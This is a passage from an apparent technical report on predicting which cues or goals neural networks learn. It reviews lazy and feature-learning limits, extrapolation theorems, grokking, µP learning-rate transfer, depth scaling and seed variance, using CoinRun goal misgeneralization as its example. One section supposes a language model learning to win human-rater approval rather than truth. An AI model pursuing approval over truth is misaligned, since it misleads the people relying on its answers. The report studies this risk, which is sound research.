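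The pattern resembles what Koch and colleagues found when they moved the coin in a few per cent of the training levels. Singular learning theory also predicts a similar delay, because the better rule has to reduce the loss enough to outweigh its complexity. The delay here instead occurs because the shortcut removes the gradient from which the network would learn the better rule. It might be possible to tell the two explanations apart, since only the gradient explanation depends on how quickly the shortcut's margin grows.

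### Theorems about unfamiliar inputs

A few theorems describe a network's behaviour far outside its training data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, study lazy ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They prove that if we start at the origin and move outwards in any direction $v$, the output soon becomes a straight line:

$$\frac{f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)}{h}\ \to\ \beta_v \quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

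The network's slope approaches $\beta_v$, which depends on the direction and the training data, with an error that shrinks like $1/t$. In the paper's experiments, networks of many depths and widths became close to linear almost immediately outside the range of the training data. If a network learned $x^2$ between $-1$ and $1$ and then continued with its slope at $x=1$, it would predict 19 at $x=10$ instead of 100.

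Xu and colleagues also prove that if the correct rule is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, then with enough examples the network learns the rule everywhere, including arbitrarily far from the data. In their experiments, networks extrapolated badly when one component of the input was constant in training or when some components were always positive.

In the three-cue problem, every training input lies on a single line through the origin, so the data do not cover every direction. Xu and colleagues note that a collection of photographs where camels appear only in deserts has the same gap. To meet the condition for the coin and the wall, we would need levels where the two are apart, and those levels would also remove the ambiguity. We can therefore use the theorem to check whether we have enough data to be safe, but not to predict which cue the network follows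 when we don't.

Another result concerns inputs that never vary in training. We can write any function of $+1$ and $-1$ inputs as a polynomial, and its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in one term. XOR, for example, has degree 2. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) studies the lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data. If the first $k$ inputs always had the values $c_1,\dots,c_k$ in training, and $f$ is the correct rule, that polynomial can be

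$$f(c_1,\dots,c_k,\,x_{k+1},\dots,x_d).$$

A network that learns the lowest-degree polynomial fitting its training data treats any input that never varied in training as fixed at its old value, even when that input later changes. *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (2024) gives a short proof of the key step. If a polynomial fits the data and uses an input that never varied, replacing that input with its constant value gives a new polynomial that still fits, and the terms that contained the input now have a lower degree. The original polynomial therefore wasn't the lowest-degree solution.

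We can apply this to a simplified version of CoinRun. Suppose one input is $+1$ if the coin is to the agent's right and $-1$ if it is to the left, and the correct action is to move towards the coin. In training the coin is always to the right, so the lowest-degree solution is the constant function "move right", which is what the agent appeared to learn.

Suppose instead that half of the training levels are mirror images, so that the coin and the wall are sometimes both on the left. The two directions then vary but always agree, and "follow the coin" and "follow the wall" both have degree 1. The full criterion also minimizes the squared coefficients within each degree, so it gives each cue a weight of one half. When the cues conflict, the output is zero, so the theory doesn't predict which one the network will follow.

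The forecast therefore depends on which quantities we treat as inputs, and a real agent receives only pixels. It also depends on whether the network finds the lowest-degree solution. LaBonte and Muthukumar's result suggests that it may, since their network learned a degree-1 rule before a degree-2 rule, even though the degree-1 rule did not fit all the data.

### Grokking as a change of regime

A single network can begin in lazy training and later move to feature learning. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that this transition explains grokking, or delayed generalization. They argue that the network first approaches the kernel regression solution with its initial features, and that its features later adapt, moving it to a solution that works on new data.

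The main example is a network with one hidden layer that learns the square of a weighted sum of $D$ inputs. The initial kernel has an eigenvalue of $1/D$ for linear functions but only $2\epsilon/D^2$ for quadratic ones, where $\epsilon$ measures how curved the units' response is. A lazy network therefore needs about $D^2/(2\epsilon)$ examples, while a feature-learning network can learn from a number proportional to $D$. If $D=100$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, the lazy network needs about 10,000. With a dataset between these two sizes, the network can memorize early and generalize only after its features have changed.

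Kumar and colleagues could control the delay by multiplying the network's output by a constant. A large multiplier, which makes the network lazier, lengthened the delay, and a small one removed it. Changing the multiplier alone also eliminated grokking in a small transformer that learned modular addition. Earlier explanations had relied on weight decay, a penalty that steadily shrinks every weight, but these networks grokked without it, even as their weights grew. Lin's modular addition experiment also fits this account, since the useful waves in the kernel developed mainly around the time of grokking.

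*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes the two stages mathematically. Training first converges quickly to the lazy solution, then drifts slowly towards the feature-learning one. Chizat and Bach show the same sequence in a classifier that started with very large weights. The classifier first approached the largest margin for the tangent kernel and ended near the largest margin for feature learning.

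Suppose we train the diagonal network on the three-cue problem, starting at $\alpha=1$, and add weight decay at a small rate $\kappa$. The formula for the solution still holds approximately, but with $\alpha$ replaced by $\alpha e^{-\kappa t}$, so the solution slowly moves down the table. The network's output on the conflicting input starts at $-0.16$, changes sign at a time of about $2/\kappa$, and then climbs towards $+1$. The training error stays close to zero throughout, so an evaluator who looked only at performance on the training distribution would not notice that the network had changed which cue it followed.

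Not everyone accepts this account of grokking. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) finds that the effect of the output multiplier can be confounded with the effects of other settings, and concludes that the account has limited applicability to transformers. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) argues that there is no abrupt switch, because the internal features improve slowly throughout training while the last layer stays biased towards the training examples. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites a proof that grokking can occur even in ridge regression, where the features never change. So a late improvement on test data does not by itself show that a network has changed regime. The sign change in the three-cue problem does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, but it is a result about a toy network.

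### From cues to goals

These results seem most relevant to goals that amount to choosing between visible objects. Brown and Young's maze agents largely behaved as if each object had a fixed score. A theory that could calculate these scores from the training data and the network's design would come close to predicting learned goals in the behavioural sense, at least in those mazes.

CoinRun is harder because the agent does not receive separate "coin" and "wall" inputs of known strength. The coin covers few pixels, and the experiments on pixel area suggest that a network would rely on something larger. This fits what happened, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards. A real test would use the theory to calculate the strengths of several cues in a new game, predict which one the agent will follow, and only then move the objects apart.

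The two regimes also differ in how goal-like their solutions are. A lazy network blends all the cues, so its choice could change from one level to the next as minor cues appear and disappear. A feature-learning network tends to rely mostly on the strongest cue, so it should behave more consistently when cues conflict. If so, describing a system as pursuing a single objective should work better the closer it is to the feature-learning limit. This is a conjecture based on small models, and neither it nor the theorems concern learned goals in the internal sense.

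We lack a measure of cue strength for the goals that most worry safety researchers. In a language model's training data, "this answer is true" and "a human rater will approve of this answer" may agree almost all the time. We can't compare these cues by counting pixels, and we don't know which has the lower degree as a function of the model's inputs. The work on XOR still gives some reason for concern. If approval is easier to learn, a model could learn it first, and training on the rare examples where the two conflict might then take a very long time to correct this.

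## How close production models are to either limit

A lazy network blends many cues, while a feature-learning network tends to rely on the strongest one, so a forecast about a production model depends on which limit the model resembles. Because nobody can train an infinitely wide network for comparison, researchers compare a real network with its own linear approximation, or train the same design at several widths and check whether the results converge as width increases.

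### Real networks and their linear approximations

A gap between a real network and its linear approximation means the network is some distance from the lazy limit. Early comparisons, including the one interstice cited, found larger gaps on harder tasks.

The gap between real networks and their linear approximations depends on more than the difficulty of the task. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) compared the two on CIFAR images with artificial labels. The linear approximations did much better than the real networks when the label was the sign of an eigenfunction of the network's own initial kernel, but much worse when the label depended only on the input's position along a single direction. The gap also depended on the network's design and the amount of data.

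Even so, the real networks and their approximations agreed on which tasks were harder. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measure how well a rule $f$ suits the kernel by its alignment,

$$A(f) = \mathbb E_{x,x'}\big[f(x)\,\Theta(x,x')\,f(x')\big],$$

which for an eigenfunction is simply the eigenvalue. Rules with higher alignment were easier to learn for real networks too. Lazy theory may therefore be useful for networks that aren't lazy. We could calculate the alignment of "the coin is to the right" and "the wall is to the right", and expect an agent to find the better-aligned rule easier. But these experiments trained a separate network on each rule, so they do not establish which rule wins when both fit the same data.

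These results are several years old and concern image classifiers. Later work has qualified them but not overturned them. Sernau's experiments suggest that the choice of optimizer explains part of the gap. Litman and Guo saw a kernel change by several times its initial size, which rules out the lazy limit for that network. Simon and colleagues note that linearized networks often appear to need far more data than real ones, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear. The case against the lazy limit is therefore strong for training from scratch and weaker for fine-tuning.

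### Agreement across widths

The best evidence for the feature-learning limit comes from *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained residual networks on images and transformers on text, using µP, and compared networks of different widths throughout training. They used their widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one. If networks steadily behave more like the widest one as width increases, and the difference between successive widths keeps shrinking, a limit probably exists and the widest network is probably near it.

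The width at which the loss curves settled depended heavily on the task.

| Dataset | Length of training | Width needed for near-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, 5 million small images | One pass | About 128 |
| ImageNet | Four passes, with heavily altered copies of the images | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, encyclopedia text | One pass | About 4,000 |

Wide networks of different widths agreed on much more than average loss. They gave nearly the same score to the correct answer on individual test images and words, and the root-mean-square distance from the widest network's scores shrank steadily as width increased. Their hidden layers also agreed in the distribution of activity across units and in how similarly they responded to different inputs. In transformers, the attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on the others, agreed too. The sharpness of the loss, meaning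 its greatest curvature, changed in nearly the same way during training at different widths.

These widths are realistic, since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has a width of 12,288. But on the harder tasks, the width needed to stay close to the limit grew with the length of training. Narrow networks followed the wide ones at first and then fell behind. GPT-3 trained on roughly 3,000 times as much text as Wikitext-103 contains, so a width that suffices for Wikitext-103 is weak evidence that GPT-3 was close to its limit. Vyas and colleagues say that their results support a limit only when training time stays fixed.

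The way narrow networks fell behind is also informative. After substantial training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103, the loss at width $n$ closely followed

$$\text{loss} = D + C\,n^{-\beta},$$

with an exponent $\beta$ that differed between the tasks and was significantly different from 1. Standard calculations of finite-width corrections to the mean-field limit give $\beta=1$ for every task. The limit may still be the right destination, but at this stage of training those calculations do not give the distance to it.

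Narrow networks differ from wide ones by more than the noise from random initialization. Vyas and colleagues removed that noise by averaging the outputs of many narrow networks with different random starts, but the average still did worse than a single wide network. In a small lazy example, the kernel's eigenvalues were almost the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the correct answer lay in patterns that the kernel learns slowly. A similar analysis of trained image networks gave similar results. Width can therefore change which patterns are easy to learn, which could matter when two cues compete.

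Networks of different widths agreed less when the training data was repeated. On 200,000 images used many times, the error on the training set did not converge even at the largest widths, although the error on new images did. When half the labels in a smaller set were wrong, the differences between widths became large, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones.

### Learning rates that transfer

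Engineers care about µP for a more practical reason. A large model is too expensive to train many times with different learning rates, so they want to find the best rate on a small model and reuse it on the large one. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) defines transfer to mean that the best learning rate $\eta_n$ at width $n$ approaches a constant $\eta_\infty>0$ as the width grows. Yang and Hu had given only heuristic reasons to expect this under µP. The 2025 paper proves it for deep linear networks.

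Several developers use µP. *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) lists language models whose published recipes include some variant of it, among them Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The paper also reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, that configuration files for xAI's Grok-2 suggest µP, and that OpenAI's GPT-4 report cites a µP paper with OpenAI co-authors. These last three are hints of varying strength. Citing a paper does not show that OpenAI used its method, and most frontier developers do not disclose how they scale their weights and learning rates. *GQA-μP* (Chickering, Wang and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of the chip company Cerebras, extends µP to a memory-saving form of attention common in large language models.

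Suppose a developer does use µP and finds that learning rates transfer perfectly. This is weaker evidence for the infinite-width limit than it might seem. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, describe the loss near the best learning rate by a formula that, in its simplest form, is

$$L_n(\nu) = L_\infty + A\,n^{-a} + \frac{H}{2}\big(\nu-\nu_\infty-B\,n^{-b}\big)^2,$$

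where $\nu$ is the logarithm of the learning rate. The loss approaches its limit at a speed set by $a$, and the best learning rate approaches its own at a speed set by $b$. If $a=0.25$ and $b=1$, making the network 16 times wider halves the remaining gap in the loss but shrinks the error in the learning rate 16-fold. The learning rate can settle long before the network does. In fact, transfer would have little practical value otherwise, because nobody would pay for the larger model if its loss had already converged.

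For language models trained with µP, the full formula fitted the measured losses with a mean squared error of 0.0034. According to the fit, each doubling of width made the loss about six times less sensitive to learning-rate errors, relative to the benefit still available from more width.

A stable learning rate may depend on very little of what a network computes. Gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $c$ becomes unstable if the learning rate exceeds $2/c$. If the steepest curvature is the same at every width, the highest usable learning rate will be too. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) cites an analysis that found the steepest curvature to be consistent across widths under µP, and Vyas and colleagues observed something similar. Two networks could have the same steepest curvature even if one runs to the coin and the other runs to the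 wall.

### Weight decay and the embedding layer

Recent experiments also cast doubt on whether µP works for the reasons its derivation gives. Kosson and colleagues start from an identity for a single layer with weights $W$ and outputs $Y$:

$$\frac{\|\Delta Y\|}{\|Y\|} = r\,\frac{\|\Delta W\|}{\|W\|}.$$

The ratio $r$ measures how well a weight update lines up with the layer's inputs, relative to how well the existing weights do. µP is based on the assumption that updates line up well and random weights poorly, so that $r$ grows like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the network's width. Relative weight changes should then be a quarter as large in a network 16 times wider for its features to change equally fast.

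When Kosson and colleagues trained language models of the Llama design, the assumption held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, so wide and narrow networks needed relative weight changes of the same size. Weight decay produced these equal changes. With AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models, the relative change settles at a value proportional to $\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the decay strength. For a network 16 times wider, µP divides $\eta$ by 16. If $\lambda$ stays the same, the relative changes become four times smaller, as intended. In the version known as independent weight decay, $\lambda$ rises 16-fold, so $\eta\lambda$ doesn't change and µP's adjustment disappears later in training. This was the version that gave good transfer, in tests with up to a billion weights and 20 billion tokens of text (a token is a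 word or part of a word).

µP's remaining effect is that the wide network takes smaller steps early in training, as it would with a learning-rate warm-up. Kosson and colleagues replaced µP's scaling with a stronger warm-up and got similar transfer, although µP still seemed slightly more stable at high learning rates.

They attribute the assumption's failure largely to batch size. In a simplified calculation, a training example's own contribution to an update lines up perfectly with that example, and the other $B-1$ examples in the batch add random interference. At width $n$, the interference is about $\sqrt{B/n}$ times as large as the example's own contribution. Their batches contained 1,048,576 tokens, so this ratio is about 23 at width 2,048. It goes to zero as width goes to infinity with the batch size fixed.

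Kalra and Barkeshli looked for a different cause by identifying four differences between µP and standard scaling in a transformer and testing all 16 combinations. Almost all of µP's advantage came from the embedding layer, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers. Standard scaling lowers every learning rate in proportion to width. Hidden layers need this because each unit adds up $n$ inputs, but an embedding looks up a row without summing, so the reduction only slows its training. Raising the embedding learning rate alone made standard scaling about as good as µP, and lowering it under µP brought back the instabilities of standard scaling.

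The two explanations are compatible. Kalra and Barkeshli lowered the hidden layers' learning rates with width in both schemes and raised the weight decay to compensate, so all their comparisons included the kind of decay that Kosson and colleagues recommend. In their experiments, weight decay made the losses easier to predict but, when data grew along with the model, made the results more sensitive to an error in the learning rate.

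Researchers disagree about how badly µP's assumptions fail. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, found that alignment depended very little on width even after about 2,000 batches. But they measured the effect of the total change in the weights since initialization, relative to the largest effect it could have on any input. Kosson and colleagues measured the effect of single updates relative to the updates' overall size, so the two measurements could both be right. More importantly for this report, engineers can get good transfer whether or not µP's stated assumptions hold, so transfer alone doesn't show that a model is near the µP limit.

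### Standard scaling at large learning rates

A developer who has not adopted µP probably uses something like the standard scaling, with one learning rate for the whole network. Under Yang and Hu's classification, such a network should become lazy as its width $n$ grows, because any learning rate above about $1/n$ makes its output explode. In practice, the best learning rate falls more slowly, often like $1/\sqrt n$, and the network still trains stably and learns features.

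Finite width is an unlikely explanation, because Haas and colleagues found the discrepancy especially pronounced in shallow networks after a single pass through the data, where finite-width effects have little opportunity to build up. They trace the discrepancy to the loss function. A classifier or language model produces a raw score for each possible answer, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the training signal for each score is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct one, so it stays between $-1$ and $1$ however large the scores become. With squared error, the signal is the error in the score itself, so it grows with the score until training breaks down.

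If the learning rate falls with width $n$ like $n^{-c}$, deep networks with the standard scaling and cross-entropy loss have three regimes. When $c\ge1$, everything stays finite, but training no longer changes the features in the infinite-width limit. When $c$ is between ½ and 1, the output scores grow like $n^{1-c}$ while the hidden layers remain stable. At exactly ½, the infinite-width limit is well defined and every hidden layer learns features. Below ½, training fails. With squared error, the middle regime does not exist.

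The proof concerns plain gradient descent in fully connected networks, but experiments with transformers and other optimizers gave broadly consistent results. A language model with an undisclosed recipe is therefore unlikely to be lazy merely because its developer did not use µP. But it may be near a different feature-learning limit, which could affect its behaviour. At $c=½$ the scores grow like $\sqrt n$. Suppose a model of width 1,000 scores one action 1 point higher than another, so it chooses that action 73% of the time. If this gap grew at the same rate as the scores, it would be 4 points in a model 16 times wider, which would choose the action 98% of the time. Both models would appear to have the same goal, but the wider one would pursue it more reliably. Under µP, the scores would approach finite values and the choice would remain uncertain.

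### More data than width

These limits usually hold the amount of training fixed as width grows, but production models are trained on more data as they get wider. A layer of width $n$ has about $n^2$ weights. If developers keep the number of tokens per weight constant, a common practice, doubling the width quadruples both the weights and the data. The ratio of data to width then doubles, so even a limit that lets data grow in proportion to width would eventually have too little data.

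Transfer results have the same gap. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that µP doesn't directly cover larger datasets. The proofs that do allow longer training are for very simple networks. Sakai and Imaizumi (2026), in *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, study a linear network in which only one layer trains. They ask whether the cost of reusing the small network's learning rate becomes negligible compared with the difference in loss between the widths. With $T$ training steps, the ratio of the two is about

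$$\frac{\text{cost of not retuning}}{\text{difference in loss}} \sim \frac{T}{\sqrt n},$$

so transfer works well if $T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. At width 2,048, $\sqrt n$ is about 45, while the 20-billion-token run by Kosson and colleagues took about 19,000 steps. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and transfer clearly works far beyond it, but nobody has a theorem that explains why. Sakai and Imaizumi also construct data for which the best learning rate converges at the usual speed and yet the cost of reusing it never becomes negligible.

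*Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon, 2026) gives direct evidence that the fixed-data picture fails for language models. It examines the singular values of weight matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A random matrix has a smooth spread of these values, called the bulk. Each training example adds one simple component to the matrix. If the number of components stays fixed while the matrix grows, the bulk doesn't change and a few large values stand out from it.

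Image networks trained on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, and a network of width 256 behaved much like one of width 2,048. But in small language models trained on 4 billion tokens, at widths from 192 to 1,536, the bulk itself changed shape, so training had reorganized the matrices much more thoroughly than the theory allows. An ImageNet classifier showed the same effect. Lauditi and colleagues suspect that the large number of possible outputs causes this, since a language model may have 50,000 possible output tokens but a width of only 768. Their solvable model of this situation covers a single training step in a linear network.

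Theorists have responded with joint limits, in which data and width grow together. *Lecture notes* (2026) gives the simplest version, $P=\alpha n$, where $P$ is the number of examples, $n$ is the width and $\alpha$ is constant. In the Bayesian version of the lazy limit, with $P$ fixed, the hidden layers depend on the training inputs but not on the correct answers. If $P$ grows with $n$, the answers can affect the hidden layers too, even under the same scaling rule.

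*Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (2026) derives the best possible learner's performance in a related limit, where the data come from a network whose width is proportional to the number of input components $d$. Each feature of that network becomes learnable only above a threshold number of examples, which is lower for stronger features. A feature contributes its whole weight to the error until it crosses its threshold, and about $d/P$ afterwards. The paper treats networks with one or two hidden layers and relies partly on unproven steps. If something similar holds for real models, a cue too weak to learn from a small dataset could suddenly become learnable from a larger one, and what a model learned at one scale would not determine which cue it follows at the next.

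### Depth

Production models are also deep, and the limit of infinite depth involves a choice that has no counterpart in width. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to a running total:

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + L^{-s}\,g(h_\ell, W_\ell),\qquad \ell = 1,\dots,L.$$

The factor $L^{-s}$ keeps the sum of the corrections from growing with the depth $L$. At initialization the corrections point in random directions, so $L$ of them add up to about $\sqrt L$ times the size of one. With $s=½$, the sum stays at order one and changes randomly from layer to layer, as in diffusion. With $s=1$, the random corrections cancel almost completely, and the sum changes smoothly.

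Training can make the corrections reinforce each other, so each layer needs to change its correction by only about $1/L$ to change the total by an amount of order one. This means $g$ itself changes by about $L^{s-1}$, which is of order one when $s=1$ but only $1/\sqrt L$ when $s=½$, or about 7% in a network with 179 layers. With $s=½$, each layer therefore becomes lazy with respect to its own weights as depth grows, even though the network as a whole still learns features.

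*Don't be lazy* (2025) compared the two rules in transformers, along with µP without a depth correction. The rule with $s=1$ is called CompleteP. The losses on held-out text were as follows.

| Layers | µP alone | $1/\sqrt L$ | $1/L$ (CompleteP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| 179 | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

CompleteP needed 11.8% less computation than µP at 32 layers and 34.4% less at 179, while the $1/\sqrt L$ rule wasted about a fifth or more of its computation. Chickering and colleagues have since derived the same scaling from a different definition of feature learning.

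Scores on individual tests differed more than the losses. At 179 layers, the $1/\sqrt L$ model's loss was only 1.3% higher than the µP model's. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the $1/\sqrt L$ model scored 43.8% and the µP model 51.8%. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, they scored 70.5% and 69.6%, a difference within the margin of error. Some of the gap on LAMBADA could be variation between training runs, but it suggests that two models with nearly the same average loss can differ substantially on a particular kind of input.

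The mathematics is more developed for the $1/\sqrt L$ rule, although it performed worse. In *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*, Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) prove that residual networks with this rule approach a definite limit during training. Their result removes one of the main obstacles to solving deep feature-learning networks, the correlation that arises because training uses each weight matrix both forwards and backwards. This correlation remains at infinite width, but each layer contributes only about $1/L^2$ to it, compared with $1/L$ for the main effect of training, so it disappears as depth grows. Yao and colleagues also broke the correlation in networks of width 128 by starting the backward pass from different random weights, and the losses hardly changed once the network was moderately deep.

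On CIFAR-10, the distance from this limit shrank roughly as $1/L+1/n$ after 30 passes through the data. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) found something similar in networks without nonlinear units. The typical error in the output fell as $1/\sqrt n$ with width and at a rate approaching $1/L$ with depth, and the order of the two limits made no difference. If the constants were one, a network with 100 layers of width 10,000 would have an error of about 1% from its finite width and another 1% from its finite depth. Extra depth therefore brings these residual networks closer to the limit, whereas in plain fully connected networks, which are governed by the ratio $L/n$, it makes the infinite-width description less accurate. But the theorem by Yao and colleagues allows only one weight matrix in each residual block, while the blocks of a transformer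 contain several, and the linear experiment followed only 15 training steps.

### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

Experiments have shown that under µP, and for a fixed length of training, the loss, the predictions on individual held-out examples, the similarities between inputs in the hidden layers, the attention patterns and the sharpness all converge as width increases. They have not shown this for off-distribution behaviour. Vyas and colleagues tested their networks on images and text from the same collections as the training data, and the research on learning rates mostly measures loss.

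We can't infer it from the other quantities either. In the three-cue problem of the previous section, every row of the table fits the training data perfectly and gives the same output on every new input from the same source. Two networks from different rows would therefore agree on every held-out example, but they could still give opposite answers when the cues conflict. Comparing their hidden layers on ordinary inputs might not help, because the cues all agree on those inputs, so any two that share one cue share the others too.

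Yang and Hu's convergence theorem gives some reason for optimism because it also covers levels where the coin has been moved, but it doesn't specify how wide the network must be. Training corrects errors only on familiar inputs, so outputs on unfamiliar ones may well need a wider network to converge.

Testing this would take fairly little compute. Researchers could train CoinRun agents at five or six widths under µP, move the coin, and check whether the share of levels in which the agent runs past it stops changing much as width increases. If so, developers might be able to forecast some of a large model's goals from a small one, much as they now forecast its learning rate, without solving any equations. The forecast would be most likely to fail where the larger model also trains on more data and learns a feature that the smaller one lacks.

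## Whether repeated training runs generalize alike

Forecasting a large model's goals from a small one assumes that a second small model, trained the same way, would have the same goals. Each training run uses a random seed, a number that sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training examples. If two seeds can produce agents that behave alike on the training levels but pursue different objects elsewhere, a forecast based only on the design and the data cannot be right about both agents.

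The feature-learning limit makes a clear prediction here. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, collect into one list $q$ the network's outputs and the kernels of every layer at every moment of training. Across random initializations, the probability of a particular history is

$$p(q)\propto e^{\,nS(q)},$$

where $n$ is the width and $S$ does not depend on it. Suppose $S$ is 0 for the likeliest history and $-0.01$ for another. At width 100, the second history is 0.37 times as probable as the first. At width 10,000, it is about $4\times10^{-44}$ times as probable. In the limit only the likeliest history remains, so the kernels and outputs follow one deterministic path and every seed ends with the same function.

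The shape of $S$ near its peak gives the rate at which finite networks approach this path:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(q)\approx\frac{\Sigma}{n},$$

where $\Sigma$ does not depend on the width. If runs of width 100 typically differ by 0.1 on some input, runs of width 10,000 should differ by about 0.01. This holds for levels where the coin has moved as well as for ordinary ones, although $\Sigma$ may be larger there.

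In a small experiment, Bordelon and Pehlevan trained 1,000 networks of width 256 on a single example. The networks' disagreement about that example rose at first, then vanished as they all learned the correct output. Their disagreement about a second input, only partly similar to the first, grew and never went away. Training makes the runs agree only where it has examples. Stronger feature learning left less disagreement on the second input, which suggests that feature-learning networks should be more consistent across random seeds than nearly lazy ones.

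In the lazy limit, even an infinitely wide network keeps part of its random initial function after training, on inputs away from the training data. Two such networks, trained as agents from different seeds, could therefore go in opposite directions once the coin moves. Bordelon and Pehlevan remove the initial function's contribution by training the difference $f(x,\theta)-f(x,\theta_0)$, which starts at zero for every input. Duplicating each hidden unit and giving the copy the opposite output weight would also work. With either method, every seed produces the same kernel regression.

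### How small differences can grow

The theorems assume that the length of training and the size of the initial weights stay fixed as the width grows. If those change with the width, tiny differences between runs with different seeds can become large, especially when two solutions are equally good.

Suppose two cues have the same strength and always agree in training, and the network is diagonal like the one in the three-cue problem but one layer deeper, so that the weight on each cue is $\beta_i=u_i^3$. The gradient for $u_i$ is proportional to $u_i^2$, so $1/u_2-1/u_1$ stays constant throughout training. If both $u_i$ start at exactly $\alpha$, the two weights stay equal and the output is zero when the cues conflict. An infinitely wide network would have this exact balance. To imitate a network of width $n$, we can start one $u_i$ larger by a fraction $1/\sqrt n$. The results at the end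 of training are as follows.

| Width $n$ | Starting size $\alpha$ | Weights on the two cues | Output when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.56 and 0.44 | ±0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.88 and 0.12 | ±0.77 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.56 and 0.44 | ±0.12 |

The sign depends on which cue the seed favored. In the second row, a 1% head start gives one cue most of the weight. The limit's prediction of zero is correct for the average over many seeds but wrong for almost every individual run. Greater width restores the balance, but only if the starting size doesn't shrink as fast as $1/\sqrt n$.

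Long training can also split runs between two solutions, even without tiny weights. If the balance between the solutions is unstable, a difference of $1/\sqrt n$ between runs at width $n$ grows like $e^{ct}$ with training time $t$ and reaches order one at about $t=\ln n/(2c)$. This time is $4.6/c$ at width 10,000 and $6.9/c$ at width 1,000,000, so making the network 100 times wider delays the split by only 50%. The amount of data matters too. In a solvable linear network with $P$ training examples, Bordelon and Pehlevan find that the variance of the training error across seeds grows like $P/n$, and that their approximation breaks down when $P$ is comparable to $n$.

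Their calculation also leaves out the order of the data. Yang and Hu's limit is deterministic for a given sequence of training examples, but another sequence could produce a different function even at infinite width. Very small learning steps would average out most of this effect, but practical training uses fairly large ones.

### Runs that agree on ordinary tests

Training runs with nearly equal test scores can generalize very differently. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times from the same pretrained weights to judge whether one sentence implies another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

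D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a milder version in image recognition. Across 50 networks that differed only in random seed, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Both of these experiments show that the seed matters at a given width, but neither varied the width to test whether the seed matters less in wider networks.

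Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, studied a closer analogue of the coin and the wall. They trained transformers to turn statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb to the front. Every question in training fit both "move the first auxiliary" and "move the main auxiliary", the rule English uses. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule wrongly produces a question beginning with "Doesn't", while the second correctly produces one beginning with "Does".

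All the runs scored 100% on new sentences that fit both rules. On sentences that separated the rules, every run that stabilized scored either 0% or 100%. Other runs kept oscillating between the rules, even while their accuracy on sentences that fit both stayed at 100%.

The width was always 512, but the training data strongly affected what the networks learned. Besides the questions, the networks practised copying statements. Copying statements with a clause inside the subject, like the one about the unicorn, favored the English rule. When these statements had fewer than five different grammatical structures, the networks memorized the structures. With about 5 to 20, the runs were unstable and inconsistent, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the English rule. Varied data can therefore make repeated runs agree without any change in width.

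*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) comes closest to testing the prediction about width. In it, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained some transformers to add numbers and others to count. They used 200 seeds at each of seven widths from 64 to 768 for addition, and 250 seeds at each of eight widths from 64 to 1,024 for counting. They then tested the networks on longer sequences than any in training. At many widths the runs formed two clusters, one that handled the longer sequences well and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs changed gradually with width, although the most common score could jump.

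In the counting task, the failing cluster disappeared at the largest widths, as we would expect if the runs were converging on one function. But as width increased, the average score first fell and then rose, because the probability of success fell and then rose. In the addition task, both clusters remained at the largest width. Neither pattern looks like a single cluster narrowing steadily as $1/n$.

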